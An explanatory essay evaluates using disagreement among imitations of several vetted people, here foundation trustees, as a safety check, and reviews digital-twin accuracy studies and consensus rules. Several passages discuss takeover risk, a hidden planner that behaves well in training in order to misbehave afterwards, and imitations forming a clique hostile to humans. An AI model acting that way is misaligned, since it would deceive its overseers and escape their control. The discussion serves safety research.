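# Using disagreement among imitations of several humans as a safety check

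## The proposal and what it is meant to guard against

In imitation learning, an AI system learns to act as a particular person would, using records of that person's behaviour. The person is called the demonstrator. The resulting model, called an imitation, predicts what the demonstrator would do in a given situation and can act on that prediction when the demonstrator is absent. Some AI safety researchers find such systems attractive because a good imitation of a decent person ought to behave about as well as the person does. But the imitation may be poor, and the person may be less decent than they seemed. One proposed safeguard is to imitate several vetted people, let the system act only where the imitations agree, and pass the decision to a human where they disagree.

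### Copying a person and guessing a person's goals

An imitation has to learn a policy, a rule that gives a probability to each possible action in each situation. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025), in *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, write it as π: S → Δ(A), where S is the set of situations, A is the set of actions, and Δ(A) is the set of probability distributions over those actions. The learner has to estimate the demonstrator's policy from a list of situations and the action the person took in each.

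The simplest method is behaviour cloning, which treats the task as ordinary prediction from labelled examples. According to *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning methods for robots and similar machines, behaviour cloning minimises the negative log-likelihood of the recorded actions. If the model gave a recorded action probability p, the penalty is −log p, which is about 0.1 when p is 0.9 and about 4.6 when p is 0.01.

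In behaviour cloning, one mistake can lead to more. The training data cover situations the demonstrator encountered, and a small mistake can lead the imitation into a situation the demonstrator never faced, where it is more likely to err again. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) reviews a bound on these errors that Ross and Bagnell proved in 2010. If the imitation errs at a rate ε in the demonstrator's own situations, it can make up to T²ε errors over T decisions, because the first error can come at any of the T steps, with chance ε each time, and can spoil up to T of the decisions that follow. With an error rate of one in a thousand and a run of 100 decisions, the bound is 10 errors, compared with 0.1 if mistakes did not lead to further mistakes.

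Another way to use the same records is to infer why the person acted as they did. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a textbook, describes *inverse reinforcement learning* as trying to recover the demonstrator's reward function, a numerical score that the person's behaviour seems to maximise. A planner can then look for the actions that score highest. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis note that this approach can match or even surpass the demonstrator, which plain imitation is not generally supposed to do.

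The extra power of a planner that infers people's goals is a safety risk. Suppose a charitable foundation has three trustees, Ana, Ben and Carla, and receives thousands of payment requests an hour. For each request, a trustee can pay, hold (wait for more information) or refuse. A trustee spending one minute on each request could decide only sixty an hour, so the foundation trains an imitation of each trustee on their past decisions and lets the imitations decide. A system that inferred goals from the same records might conclude that the trustees value quick payment and few complaints, and then pay whoever complains loudest because that achieves both. Many reward functions fit any set of records, and a strong planner with a slightly wrong one can settle on actions that no trustee would consider. An imitation of Ana would pay the loudest complainer only if Ana would, or if it had copied her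 badly.

Today's language models are not pure imitations in this sense. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) describes all cutting-edge language models as reinforcement learners, meaning that they are trained to get high reward, with a penalty for straying from a purely predictive "base policy". The argument for imitation therefore applies only partly to a chatbot told to behave like Ana.

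### The case for imitation

*Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025) argues that an advanced imitation learner would very probably not take control of humanity and then let everyone die. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few humans who did would accept human extinction. An AI system that did both would be a very poor imitation of any human and easy to tell from one, whereas an advanced imitation learner will probably imitate well. The paper contrasts imitation learners with reinforcement learners and other long-term planners, which developers train to be as competent as possible rather than as human-like as possible.

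Most of Cohen and Hutter's paper rebuts six arguments to the contrary. The usual worry is that a subroutine inside the imitation takes control of its behaviour to pursue its own goals. Krueger (2019), in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*, argues that because human decisions come from planning, a model that predicts them well should contain something like a planner, and that "achieve X in the best possible way" may be easier to learn than "achieve X the way a person would". Cohen and Hutter answer that a predictor has to account for all its data, and that a model that predicts human-like behaviour in most contexts but optimal behaviour in a few is more complicated than one that predicts human-like behaviour throughout. They add that nobody in the data ever pursued a goal by first taking over the world.

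Krueger had already encountered a version of this answer in 2019 and called it a very good argument. He still had doubts about the order in which neural networks learn things. A network might learn the general idea of planning all at once and the human limits on planning only later, and the training in between would be dangerous. Cohen and Hutter's point about fit to the data applies best to a model at the end of training, so it does not fully address this concern.

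They also consider the possibility that a hidden planner behaves well during training in order to misbehave afterwards. They argue that as long as such a planner only approves the output of the part that does the imitating, a constant would work equally well in its place, and training should gradually remove the planner. They concede that this is "not a knockdown argument" and depends on the network's design. Cole Wyeth (2025), in *Alignment as uploading with more steps*, also wants to reach safe AI by imitating one person closely. He believes some safe algorithm for this should exist, but suspects that imitation with massive neural networks is not safe by default.

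The premise that no human has gained total control gives less support than it seems to, because nobody has had the means. People have always lived among others of similar ability, and no one has been able to think a thousand times faster than everyone else and be in a million places at once. The premise about extinction is stronger, since few people would want everyone dead, whatever their powers. But much harm falls short of extinction, and many people have caused some of it.

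### Many fast copies, and Wei Dai's objection

The gap matters because part of the appeal is being able to run many fast copies. Michael Cohen's post *Just Imitate Humans?* (2019) proposed putting a group of people in a house with a computer, showing them images, videos and other material, and recording what they type. Their keystrokes are the actions, everything between keystrokes is an observation, and the system learns the household's policy. Once the policy is good enough, the developers freeze it and run copies, possibly a very large number of them, at much faster than human speed. Cohen wanted to know whether such copies could stop anyone from building a dangerous AI, mainly by monitoring. In the discussion below the post, he was fairly sure that seven billion copies would be enough, which is about one watcher for each person on Earth, and he thought he might come to believe that a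 thousand would be enough.

A pseudonymous commenter, shminux, replied that people are reasonably benign while they have little power compared with others, but quickly stop being so in unusual cases. Shminux thought the same was true of groups that gain power, so a group of imitations would probably become a clique hostile to actual humans. Wei Dai, who has written about AI safety for many years, also worried that humans, and hence their imitations, may not be safe in extreme or unusual circumstances, but thought the idea was worth investigating.

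Being an imitation is itself an unusual circumstance. Another commenter observed that an imitation would have to make plans in a world where it can copy itself, think faster with more computing power and never get a hug, and that none of this is in the training data. Even the foundation's modest use of imitations puts them in a somewhat unfamiliar situation. Ana has never decided a thousand requests in an hour, and nobody knows how she would act as a trustee if she could.

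Cohen replied, in part, that he did not think everyone would end up dead if the demonstrators were well-adjusted, however strange things became for the imitations. He added that the real humans would keep control of rewards and punishments. The response in the thread was that having such power over a vast workforce might corrupt those humans' values. I do not think either side settled the matter there.

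Dai's objection applies however accurate the imitation is, because a perfect imitation of a person whom power would corrupt would also be corrupted by power.

### Several people, one imitation each

People who don't quite trust one person's judgment ordinarily ask a second and a third, and the proposal does the same with imitations. The developers vet several people, train a separate imitation on each, and send every decision to the whole panel of imitations. If the imitations' predictions agree sufficiently, a consensus rule turns them into an action. Otherwise the system abstains, meaning it returns no action, and defers, meaning it passes the decision to a living human. At the foundation, the usual printer's invoice is paid if all three imitations would pay it, but a trustee has to look at it if Carla's imitation would refuse.

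The imitations have to be separate because pooling the records would hide the conflicts between people. *Physical AI* treats averaging distinct strategies as a different problem from fitting the data badly. Suppose Ana always pays travel claims that lack a receipt and Ben always refuses them. A model trained on both records without their names predicts payment with probability one half. If it acts on that prediction, it pays about half of these claims at random, which neither Ana nor Ben would do. Separate imitations would predict payment with probability 1 for Ana and 0 for Ben. Cohen's 2019 scheme already kept people separate by giving each household a label, so an operator who put household 2's label in front of an observation got household 2's response. But the labels were used to choose whom to imitate, and the scheme did not compare the answers.

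Imitations can disagree because the people they imitate disagree. Ana and Ben have different views on missing receipts, and perfect copies of them would differ just as much, so more data will not resolve the disagreement. Somebody has to decide the foundation's practice, and deferring sends the question to a person who can.

The imitations can also disagree because the system is unsure what one person would do. Suppose Ben has paid only existing grantees who asked for less than 10,000 euros, and has refused only newcomers who asked for more. He may trust existing grantees, or he may not worry about small sums. These explanations predict different decisions for a newcomer who asks for 4,000 euros, so an imitation that gives them equal weight puts the chance of payment at 50 per cent. The system can resolve this uncertainty by asking Ben and learning from his answer. In the thread under *Just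 Imitate Humans?*, Cohen sketched a system that calls in the humans whenever it expects to learn more than a set amount from their next action, and imitates them otherwise. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda later proved theorems about a related design.

A person's choice may also be partly random. The 2021 paper by Cohen and colleagues gives the example of a woman at a travel agency who picks restaurants for fussy clients. She works by intuition and could not write down her probabilities. Many of the clients want variety from night to night, so an imitation that always made her most frequent choice would lose them. Similarly, Carla pays about seven in ten borderline requests, depending on how her morning has gone. If two perfect imitations of Carla each drew an action independently, they would disagree on 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42 per cent of borderline requests. Comparing their probabilities instead of their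 drawn actions removes this disagreement, since both assign a probability of 0.7 to paying.

The output "pay, 50 per cent" can mean either that the system is unsure what Ben would do or that Carla chooses at random. Cohen noted in the same thread that a model can predict with high confidence that a choice is random, in which case asking would give it no new information. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis point out that an imitation learner's data record that a driver turned right, but not the 80 per cent probability of that turn. Only repeated, similar cases can show whether a trustee's choices vary or the system has misunderstood the trustee. A system that confuses its own uncertainty with a trustee's randomness will either keep asking Carla about choices she makes at random or act on guesses about Ben.

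### Which faults the panel can catch

A copying error in one imitation is the easiest fault to catch. Ana's imitation may have learned from a run of honest invoices that a certain layout is a sign of honesty, it may have drifted into situations she never faced, or, if Krueger is right, it may contain a planner with the wrong goals. The other two imitations learned from other people's decisions and may well not make the same mistake. If they don't, the request goes to a human. Catching this kind of error does not require imitating different people. In a 2019 experiment that Cohen, Hutter and Nanda review, Menda and colleagues used an ensemble of imitators that deferred to the demonstrator when its members disagreed enough, and found the result more robust.

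The foundation's main benefit from paying for three demonstrators is protection against a vice that only one of them has. Suppose Ben favours his brother-in-law's firm and the vetting missed it. Ten faithful imitations of Ben would all pay the firm's inflated invoices, and more accurate imitations would do so more reliably. Imitations of Ana and Carla have no reason to pay, so their disagreement with Ben's imitation would send the invoice to a human. Ben's imitation could still obstruct the foundation's work, because it can send any request to the trustees by dissenting, and they cannot review many of the thousands of requests that arrive each hour.

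Comparing the imitations does not catch a flaw that all the trustees share. If all three trustees accept letters on ministry notepaper as genuine, their imitations will all pay a forger who has the right notepaper, and no human will look at the request. Suppose each imitation wrongly pays one in a hundred of the requests it should refuse. All three will then pay the same bad request one time in a million if their mistakes are independent, but one time in a hundred if the mistakes have a single common cause. Copying errors can also be shared, because imitations that developers build in the same way may acquire the same defect even when no trustee has it.

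Dai's objection is only partly about shared flaws. Power and speed might affect people differently, making Ana's imitation reckless and Ben's timid. The panel would then start to disagree, and decisions would go back to people working at human speed, in the conditions under which the foundation vetted them. If power and speed push everyone the same way, as shminux expected, the imitations will keep agreeing and the payments will continue. The foundation cannot tell from its vetting which outcome to expect, because it has only seen the trustees with ordinary powers.

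## Imitating particular people: how faithful and how distinct the copies are

A panel can catch a dispute only if its imitations differ where their demonstrators would. Suppose Carla would refuse a grant that Ana and Ben would approve. If Carla's imitation approves it too, the money goes out and no trustee looks at the request. So the foundation needs imitations that are accurate where the trustees disagree, which is harder than being accurate on average.

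Most of the evidence on copying particular people concerns digital twins, which are language models that use a real person's past answers or interviews to answer new questions as that person would. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026), a study of twins made from socio-economic survey data, calls every twin a lossy representation because no set of inputs fully captures a person.

### How developers build a twin

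The simpler method leaves the language model unchanged and puts information about the person in the prompt, the text the model receives before it answers. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, a large study run from Columbia University, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) gave a model each participant's answers to more than 500 questions, about 128,000 characters on demographics, personality, cognitive ability, economic preferences and behaviour in classic experiments. They then added a new survey with the answers removed and asked the model to fill it in as that participant.

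The other method is fine-tuning, further training that changes the model's weights. *Synthetic Personalities* reports that Kolluri and colleagues fine-tuned two open models on 2.9 million responses from 210 social science experiments. On studies left out of the training data, the spread of the models' answers matched the human spread 12 to 13 per cent better than GPT-4o's did. This training teaches a model how people in general respond, so a developer who wants to imitate Ana still has to supply her data.

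With either method, the twins in a set usually share one base model. That model can answer every question without any personal material, and the twins will differ only as far as that material changes their answers.

### Why a good average can hide identical copies

Suppose the trustees rate their willingness to fund a youth orchestra from 1 to 7, and a trustee who answers 5 or more would pay. Ana answers 3, Ben 4 and Carla 5, so they are split. A model that answers 4 for everyone is off by two thirds of a point on average, which is an accuracy of 0.89 on a scale six points wide, but all three copies would refuse and the split would be lost. A model that answers 4, 5 and 6 is a full point too high every time, so its accuracy is only 0.83. It still makes the better panel, because it ranks the trustees perfectly and its copies are split, which sends the request to a human.

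Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, test this by dividing each answer into the item mean, which is the average human answer to that question, and the person's deviation from it. Predicting the item mean for everyone uses no information about the individual, so a twin should be more accurate. In all four public datasets of twins and similar simulated respondents, however, the item mean was more accurate, by 1.1 to 2.9 points on a 100-point scale. In a review of earlier work, Ahn and colleagues found only six studies that compared predictions with each participant's answers across several questions, and none reported this baseline.

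An early result from Twin-2K-500, a public dataset on about 2,000 Americans made for building twins, is less encouraging when the twins are compared with the item mean. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) reports that, in the dataset's first results, the twins reached 71.7 per cent accuracy, about 87.7 per cent of the accuracy with which people reproduced their own earlier answers. The twins also showed about half of the behavioural effects found in the humans. People's own consistency is a sensible benchmark, since a copy can't be expected to be steadier than the person it imitates. But when Ahn and colleagues reconstructed the evaluation, the twins reached 89.0 per cent of human consistency, while the item mean reached 92.6 per cent.

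### The Columbia mega-study

Between April and June 2025, Peng and colleagues gave new tasks to people surveyed for Twin-2K-500. They ran 19 studies with 1,784 participants and 164 outcomes, such as willingness to share a news story or the likelihood of applying for a job. They registered the outcomes and basic measures before collecting data. Each twin answered the same questions as its human, in the same experimental condition. For comparison, the researchers also ran the model with only 14 demographic facts about the person and with no personal data, and they generated random answers without the model.

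| Information about the person | Accuracy | Mean correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Over 500 past answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| None | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |

Accuracy here is one minus the average gap between the twin's answer and the human's, with the gap measured as a fraction of the scale's width. If the human answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the accuracy is 1 − 1/6, or 0.833. Random answers score 0.629, so the twins' 0.748 is less impressive than it looks. Adding several hundred of the person's answers about personality, thinking and taste raised accuracy by 0.002 over using only age, income, party and the other demographic facts, a difference too small to tell from chance.

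The correlation measures whether the twins who give higher answers belong to the people who give higher answers. The researchers computed it across people, separately for each outcome. A value of 1 would mean that the twins lined up perfectly with their humans, even if every twin were a point too high, and 0 would mean no linear relation. The average was about 0.20, which corresponds to roughly 4 per cent of the variation between people. The personal records did help a little on this measure, which is closer to what a panel needs.

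The twins' answers also varied less than the humans'. For example, if three humans answer 1, 4 and 7 and their twins answer 3, 4 and 5, the twins' standard deviation is a third of the humans'. The twins had the smaller standard deviation in 154 of the 164 outcomes, and in 140 of those the difference was statistically clear. Their averages also differed from the humans' by about a third of a human standard deviation.

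The most important result for a panel is that the twins' answers were closer on average to the bare model's answers than to those of the people they were supposed to copy. On a scale from 0 to 100, a twin's answer was on average 25 points from its human's answer, 17.5 points from the answer the model gave with no personal data, and 13 points from the answer the model gave with demographics alone.

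Peng and colleagues describe this as a prior that carries too much weight, meaning that the model starts from its own default answer and the personal data do not move it far enough. Suppose a trustee pays a claim when their willingness to pay it is above 45 out of 100. The model's default is 70, while Ana's willingness is 80 and Ben's is 30. If each copy stops halfway between the default and its person, Ana's copy is at 75 and Ben's is at 50. Both copies pay, although Ben would have refused. Ana's copy still ranks above Ben's, and each copy moved in the right direction.

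Most of the results come from GPT-4.1, a 2025 OpenAI model. The researchers also tried GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 3 Pro, a version of GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on the participants' earlier answers, and Centaur, a Llama model that other researchers had trained on 10 million human choices in psychology experiments. None significantly outperformed GPT-4.1. Turning off GPT-4.1's randomness gave the best result, raising the correlation to 0.232.

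The weak predictions are partly due to the records. The researchers trained a conventional statistical model on the same personal records and on up to 650 other people's answers to the question being predicted, and its correlation stayed below 0.29. Personality scores may be of little use in predicting whether someone will share a headline about pink bananas. But the language models also failed to use some of the available information. A simple regression that Ahn and colleagues fitted, also with the help of other people's answers, explained 9.0 per cent of the deviations in the mega-study, while the best twins explained 4.4 per cent.

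### Richer records and a newer model

The strongest evidence on the other side comes from *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), which drew on much more information about each person. An AI interviewer talked to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each about their life stories and their views on current issues. The participants then answered surveys, played economic games for money and took part in five experiments, and repeated these measures two weeks later. The first version of the work became well known for reporting that the participants' "twins", the AI imitations of them, reproduced their survey answers 85 per cent as accurately as the participants reproduced their own. The researchers have since rerun the twins on Claude Opus 5.5, a 2026 model from Anthropic, and added the baselines that the early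 studies lacked.

On 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes, always choosing the most common answer was right 59.3 per cent of the time. Twins given only demographics were right 60.4 per cent of the time, twins given the interview 69.4 per cent, and twins given the interview and the person's other survey answers 72.8 per cent. The people themselves gave the same answer two weeks later 79.5 per cent of the time. The twins given the most information therefore used what was specific to the person to close about two thirds of the gap between the most common answer and human consistency.

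Park and colleagues also repeated the mega-study's comparison with the bare model, on 200 participants. Twins given only demographics matched the model's generic answer 75 per cent of the time and their own human 61 per cent of the time, the same failure as before. Twins given the interview and survey data matched the generic answer 64 per cent of the time and their human 73 per cent of the time, and the standard deviation of the twins' answers rose from 0.70 to 0.87 of the human value. Better records can therefore weaken the pull towards the generic answer, but they did not eliminate it. A newer model does not automatically remove it either. Given only demographics, the older GPT-4o compressed the spread of answers less than Opus did.

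A likely reason these twins did so much better than the ones in the mega-study is that their records contained information relevant to the questions. The interviews stated the answer to about one in ten scored questions, though in different words from the survey's, and gave some basis for inferring the answer to another four in ten. The results of Ahn and colleagues also support this explanation. On ten Twin-2K-500 questions about which policies people support, the twins recovered 13.4 percentage points of the variation that was specific to the person and the question. On 29 other questions they recovered 0.4 points, although people differed almost as consistently on those questions.

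This is partly good news for the foundation, because Ana's past decisions on payment requests bear more closely on her next one than a personality test would. But her past decisions are most informative about familiar requests, where the trustees need the least help.

The results from the economic games are less reassuring. In these games people divided money with strangers, trusted them with it or contributed to a common pot, which is the closest the study comes to a trustee's work. No prompted twin predicted people's choices better than guessing the average choice did. Twins with the interview and survey data correlated less closely with their people (about 0.5) than demographic twins did (0.56), and their choices were too close to those of a player maximising earnings. Fine-tuning on other participants' data reduced the average error, but it did so by making the models give nearly everyone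 the same answer.

### What the copies leave out

Some differences between people's answers are due to chance on the day, and no copy could predict them. Ahn and colleagues separated these from lasting differences using Twin-2K-500, in which the same people answered the same questions twice, about four weeks apart. About 61 per cent of the variation around each question's average answer was stable. Only 6 percentage points of that came from people who answered higher or lower on every question, as a trustee who is generous with everyone would. The other 55 points were specific to the person and the question, as when Ana is generous to orchestras and strict about travel claims, and Ben is the reverse.

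The twins recovered about a third of the general differences and a tenth of the particular ones. A person's own earlier answer to the same question recovered 58 per cent of the particular ones, so most of what the twins missed could have been known. A panel needs the particular differences most, because a foundation that only wanted to know which trustee was the most generous could give each one a score without using language models.

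Making the copies more varied would not be enough to fix the problem. In the mega-study, fine-tuning raised the spread of the predictions from 63 per cent of the human spread to 93 per cent. But the share of variation that the model recovered for the right person and the right question fell from 4.3 points to 1.7, and in Twin-2K-500 a fine-tuned model fell from 5.7 points to 0.5. Copies like these would disagree about as often as people do, but on the wrong requests. The trustees would spend their time reviewing requests on which they all agree, and requests on which they disagree would still pass the check.

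In *Answering the persona, not the person*, Suchecki and Florès (2026) found a related fault in a much larger European sample. They built simulated respondents from the recorded attributes of 14,000 people in 28 countries, including their country and personal values, and compared the simulated and real answers to 15 attitude questions. The answers from Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini correlated at 0.59 and 0.55 with the typical answer for someone with that profile, but at only 0.28 and 0.26 with the actual person's answer. The models' answers were also more typical than those of the real people, which correlated at 0.44 with the typical answer for their own profile.

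The profile affected the copies' answers far more than the people's. It accounted for 19 per cent of the variation in the human answers but, measured in the same units, produced 62 per cent with Gemini and 47 per cent with GPT-5-mini. So two people with different profiles may get copies that disagree more than the people do, while two people with the same profile get nearly the same copy. Trustees of one charitable foundation, vetted by the same board, probably have rather similar profiles, so their copies would agree too much. Asking the model again does not restore the differences between individuals, because the variation between repeated runs was only 12 per cent as large as the human variation that the profile left unexplained.

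The simulated answers were also simpler in structure. Suchecki and Florès counted the effective dimensions of the answers, which is roughly the number of independent ways people differ. The count would be 1 if a single left-to-right position determined all 15 answers, and 15 if the questions were unrelated. It was 9.7 for the humans and about 5 for the two models. Real people hold odd combinations of views, and one would want a vetted outsider with such a combination on a panel.

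Models also imitate unusual people badly in another way. Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, gave models the Facebook posts of 125 users and asked them to complete a 60-item personality questionnaire as each user, with each trait scored from 1 to 5. For openness to experience, GPT-4 had an average error of 0.50, better than the 0.68 from drawing scores at random from a general population. But two small models got 0.47 without seeing any posts, and GPT-4's error was about 1.1 for the least open quarter of users, against 0.2 for the most open quarter. The sample was small and the models old or tiny, so the exact figures matter little now. It is still worth checking the error for unusual people separately, because the average over all cases can look fine while the copy of the one unusual trustee is poor.

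More recent open models show the same mixture. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, rebuilt the Twin-2K-500 twins with several of these models, including DeepSeek V4-Flash and Gemma 4. Accuracies were between 67.8 and 72.0 per cent, but most correlations across people for a single question were below 0.30, and for about half of the tasks the correlations were no better than a random baseline. The twins also made too few human mistakes. Of 16 effects found in the human sample, many of them well-known biases, most of the models reproduced between five and seven, although DeepSeek V4-Flash reproduced 11.

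One of their tasks shows how this would affect a panel. It describes a vaccine that carries its own risk, and typically about 45 per cent of people refuse it. Among the twins, between 0.2 and 9.4 per cent refused it, depending on the model. Three people picked at random would all give the same answer about 26 per cent of the time (0.55³ + 0.45³). Three of their twins would do so between 74 and 99 per cent of the time, so a panel of twins would usually agree on a question that divides people almost evenly.

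### Models of individual doctors

Machine learning researchers had a practical reason to model particular people well before digital twins, because doctors who label medical images disagree. *Who Said What* (Guan, Gulshan and colleagues, 2017) used photographs of the retina that ophthalmologists had graded from 1 to 5 for diabetic eye disease. Two doctors gave the same grade only 55.4 per cent of the time. A doctor who graded the same photograph again later repeated the earlier grade 70.7 per cent of the time, so a good part of the disagreement was inconsistency within each doctor. Copying these doctors would raise the same problem as Carla's borderline decisions, on a much larger scale.

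Networks were usually trained on the doctors' average opinion. Guan and colleagues instead gave the network a separate set of outputs for each of the 30 doctors who had graded at least 1,000 images, and one more for the remaining doctors combined. All 31 sets shared the part of the network that analyses the image. The researchers combined the 31 predictions into a diagnosis, first with equal weights and then with learned ones. Measured against grades that a committee of three specialists had settled for the test images, the error fell from 23.8 per cent for the network trained on average opinion to 21.9 per cent with equal weights and 20.6 per cent with learned weights.

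Which doctor gave which grade is therefore useful information, and pooling the records discards it. A modelled doctor whose mistakes differed from the others' also tended to get more weight. But the system always produced a grade, using the differences among the modelled doctors to improve the average and never to send an image to a human. The researchers also scored the combined answer against the committee rather than each modelled doctor against the real one. Their method shows that modelling doctors separately can be useful, but not that each model imitates its doctor well.

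In *Direct Uncertainty Prediction for Medical Second Opinions*, Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2018) wanted to find the patients about whom doctors would disagree, so that those patients could get a second opinion. They predicted disagreement without modelling individual doctors. Their measure was the chance that two randomly drawn grades differ, which is one minus the sum of the squared shares of doctors giving each grade. When two doctors in three say "mild" and one says "moderate", this is 1 − (4/9 + 1/9), or about 0.44. The researchers trained one model to predict this number directly from the photograph. They trained another to predict the shares of the grades, and computed the disagreement from those.

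Direct prediction worked better. The direct model ranked a disputed case above an undisputed one 78.1 per cent of the time, compared with 76.6 per cent for the best version of the indirect model. The gap was larger on a measure that counts wide disagreements more heavily, at 74.8 against 70.6 per cent. The improvement is modest, but Raghu and colleagues also proved that the indirect method has a built-in bias whenever the doctors know something that the model does not, such as the patient's history.

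The same bias could affect the foundation. Suppose the trustees telephone certain applicants, but the system sees only the application form. Half of the calls go well and all three trustees pay, and half go badly and all three refuse. From the form alone, the best prediction for each trustee is a 50 per cent chance of payment. These trustees never disagree, but the predictions seem to show the greatest possible dispute. The predictions would be the same if each trustee tossed a separate coin, and then the trustees would disagree on three requests in four. Separate imitations, however accurate, cannot distinguish these situations. A model trained on the trustees' actual disagreements could, provided that more than one trustee had decided each request in its training data.

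This suggests using a single model to predict whether the trustees would disagree, which would take fewer resources than the panel and could replace it, or at least supplement it. The model would not need to imitate anyone. But it would not show what to do with a request, and it could learn only about the kinds of dispute the trustees have already had.

### What a panel of such copies would do

Copies drawn towards one base model agree too often. How often depends on the records and the decisions, and the interview study suggests that good records can reduce the problem a great deal. But false agreement is the worse error for a safety check, because it lets a payment through without any trustee reviewing it, while a needless disagreement only takes a minute of a trustee's time.

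The pull towards the base model may also remove some vices. A twin that misses most small facts about Ben might well miss his fondness for his brother-in-law's firm, and would then treat the inflated invoice as the base model would. But the foundation would then be relying on the base model's judgement, which nobody vetted. In the mega-study, the twins showed the base model's leanings, and were more accepting of hiring by algorithm and more favourable to government regulation of fees than their humans were. If the three imitations are mostly one language model, the board's care in choosing Ana, Ben and Carla makes little difference. Building each copy on a different language model would help only in part, because different language models tend to make the same mistakes.

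All of this evidence comes from settings that differ from the proposal's. Most of it concerns survey answers, where being wrong has no consequences for the person, and the games involved small sums. The studies did not vet anyone for good judgment or imitate anyone from a long record of consequential work. The ophthalmologists come closest, with at least 1,000 graded images each, but they were labelling photographs for a dataset. A record of that length would not be hard to get, since a trustee making one decision a minute would produce it in about 17 hours. Imitations trained on it might resemble the person much better than twins made from questionnaires, or they might do well on the routine requests that fill any such record and fall back on the default for the rest.

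Before relying on the imitations, the foundation could hold back a few hundred requests that all three trustees had decided separately, and count how many of the requests that split the trustees also split the imitations. It could also swap the names, scoring the predictions for Ana against Ben's decisions and the predictions for Ben against Carla's. When Ahn and colleagues reassigned the mega-study's predictions to other participants in this way, the share of the deviations they explained dropped from 4.4 per cent to less than 0.04 per cent, so those twins did capture a little about the particular people they imitated. If the foundation's scores hardly dropped, its three imitations would be too alike to count as separate judges.

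## Rules for turning several predictions into one action or none

Suppose the foundation's three imitations pass this test and differ roughly where Ana, Ben and Carla do. The foundation still needs to choose a consensus rule, and it must first decide what the rule will compare.

### What the panel compares

If three imitations each write a reply to a grant applicant, the foundation will get three different letters, even when all three would approve the grant. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, note that exact matches are extremely rare when there are many possible outputs. If the foundation replied only when the letters were identical, it would almost never reply.

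One solution, generate and compare, is to have every imitation pick from the same short list, such as pay, hold and refuse, without seeing what the others picked. Another, propose and veto, is to have one imitation write the letter and each of the others answer yes or no to it. Either way there are only a few possible answers, so the rule can count them or compare their probabilities. The overlap of several policies is the sum, over all actions, of the smallest probability any of them gives each action. If Ana's imitation gives yes a probability of 0.9 and Ben's gives it 0.7, the smallest probabilities are 0.7 for yes and 0.1 for no, so their overlap is 0.8.

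Propose-and-veto works for any kind of output, but a yes from Ben's imitation is weaker evidence than it seems, because it shows only that the imitation did not object to the letter, not that it would have written it. Rodriguez, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *RankAlign*, measured the gap between what language models produce and what they endorse. For Gemma-2-2B, a small open model, "fruit" was the most likely completion of "Olives are a kind of", but its answer to whether olives are fruit was no. Across many candidate answers, the scores for producing an answer and for endorsing it had a correlation of 0.76 for categories like this one and 0.58 for synonyms. Further training raised these figures to 0.94 and 0.77, but the model then almost lost the ability to produce the right words on the synonym task.

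Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, compared the two approaches more directly. One language model answered a question, and the researchers tried three ways of using a second model to detect wrong answers. They asked it whether the answer was correct, measured how much probability it gave to the answer's words, or had it answer the question itself and checked whether the two answers matched. The scores below are roughly the chance that a method ranks a wrong answer as more suspicious than a right one, so guessing would score 0.5.

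| Use of the second model | Multiple-choice knowledge | Trivia with a source text | Trivia without one | School arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask whether the answer is correct | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| Probability it gives the answer | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| Compare with its own answer | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.90 |

Asking for approval was hardly better than guessing on three of the four tests, although the second model was always more accurate than the first. Comparing answers did best on all four. The models were small, with at most about 8 billion parameters, and most answers were only a few words long, so larger models may well be better at judging. With the middle method, the second model can also give a correct answer a low probability just because it would have worded it differently, which matters for letters.

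Larger models also approve too readily. Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 models check feedback that language models had written on 366 faulty student programs in *Beyond Consensus*. Human experts had labelled the feedback written by six of the language models. Most of the checkers approved over 96 per cent of the valid feedback but typically rejected less than 25 per cent of the invalid feedback. Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected the most invalid feedback, at 53.5 per cent, but approved only 83.8 per cent of the valid feedback. Newer models may be stricter, but anyone building a panel that relies on vetoes needs to check this first.

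The foundation should therefore generate and compare wherever a short list of actions is enough. This also suits its records, which show each trustee's decisions but not their opinions of colleagues' drafts. An imitation of Ben that has to approve Ana's letters would be making a kind of decision Ben may never have made.

### Counting votes

Suppose ten imitations vote on an action, and each independently approves a good action with probability 0.95 and a bad one with probability 0.1. If all ten must approve, a good action passes with probability 0.95¹⁰, or 59.9 per cent, and a bad one with probability 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion.

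If eight approvals are enough, the chance of passing is the sum of the chances of exactly eight, nine and ten approvals. For a good action this is 45 × 0.95⁸ × 0.05² + 10 × 0.95⁹ × 0.05 + 0.95¹⁰, or 98.8 per cent. The factors 45 and 10 appear because there are 45 ways for two of the ten imitations to dissent and 10 ways for one to dissent.

| Approvals needed out of ten | Good actions that pass | Bad actions that pass |
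|---|---|---|
| 10 | 59.9% | 1 in 10 billion |
| 9 | 91.4% | 9 in 1 billion |
| 8 | 98.8% | 4 in 10 million |
| 7 | 99.9% | 9 in 1 million |
| 6 | 99.99% | 1.5 in 10,000 |

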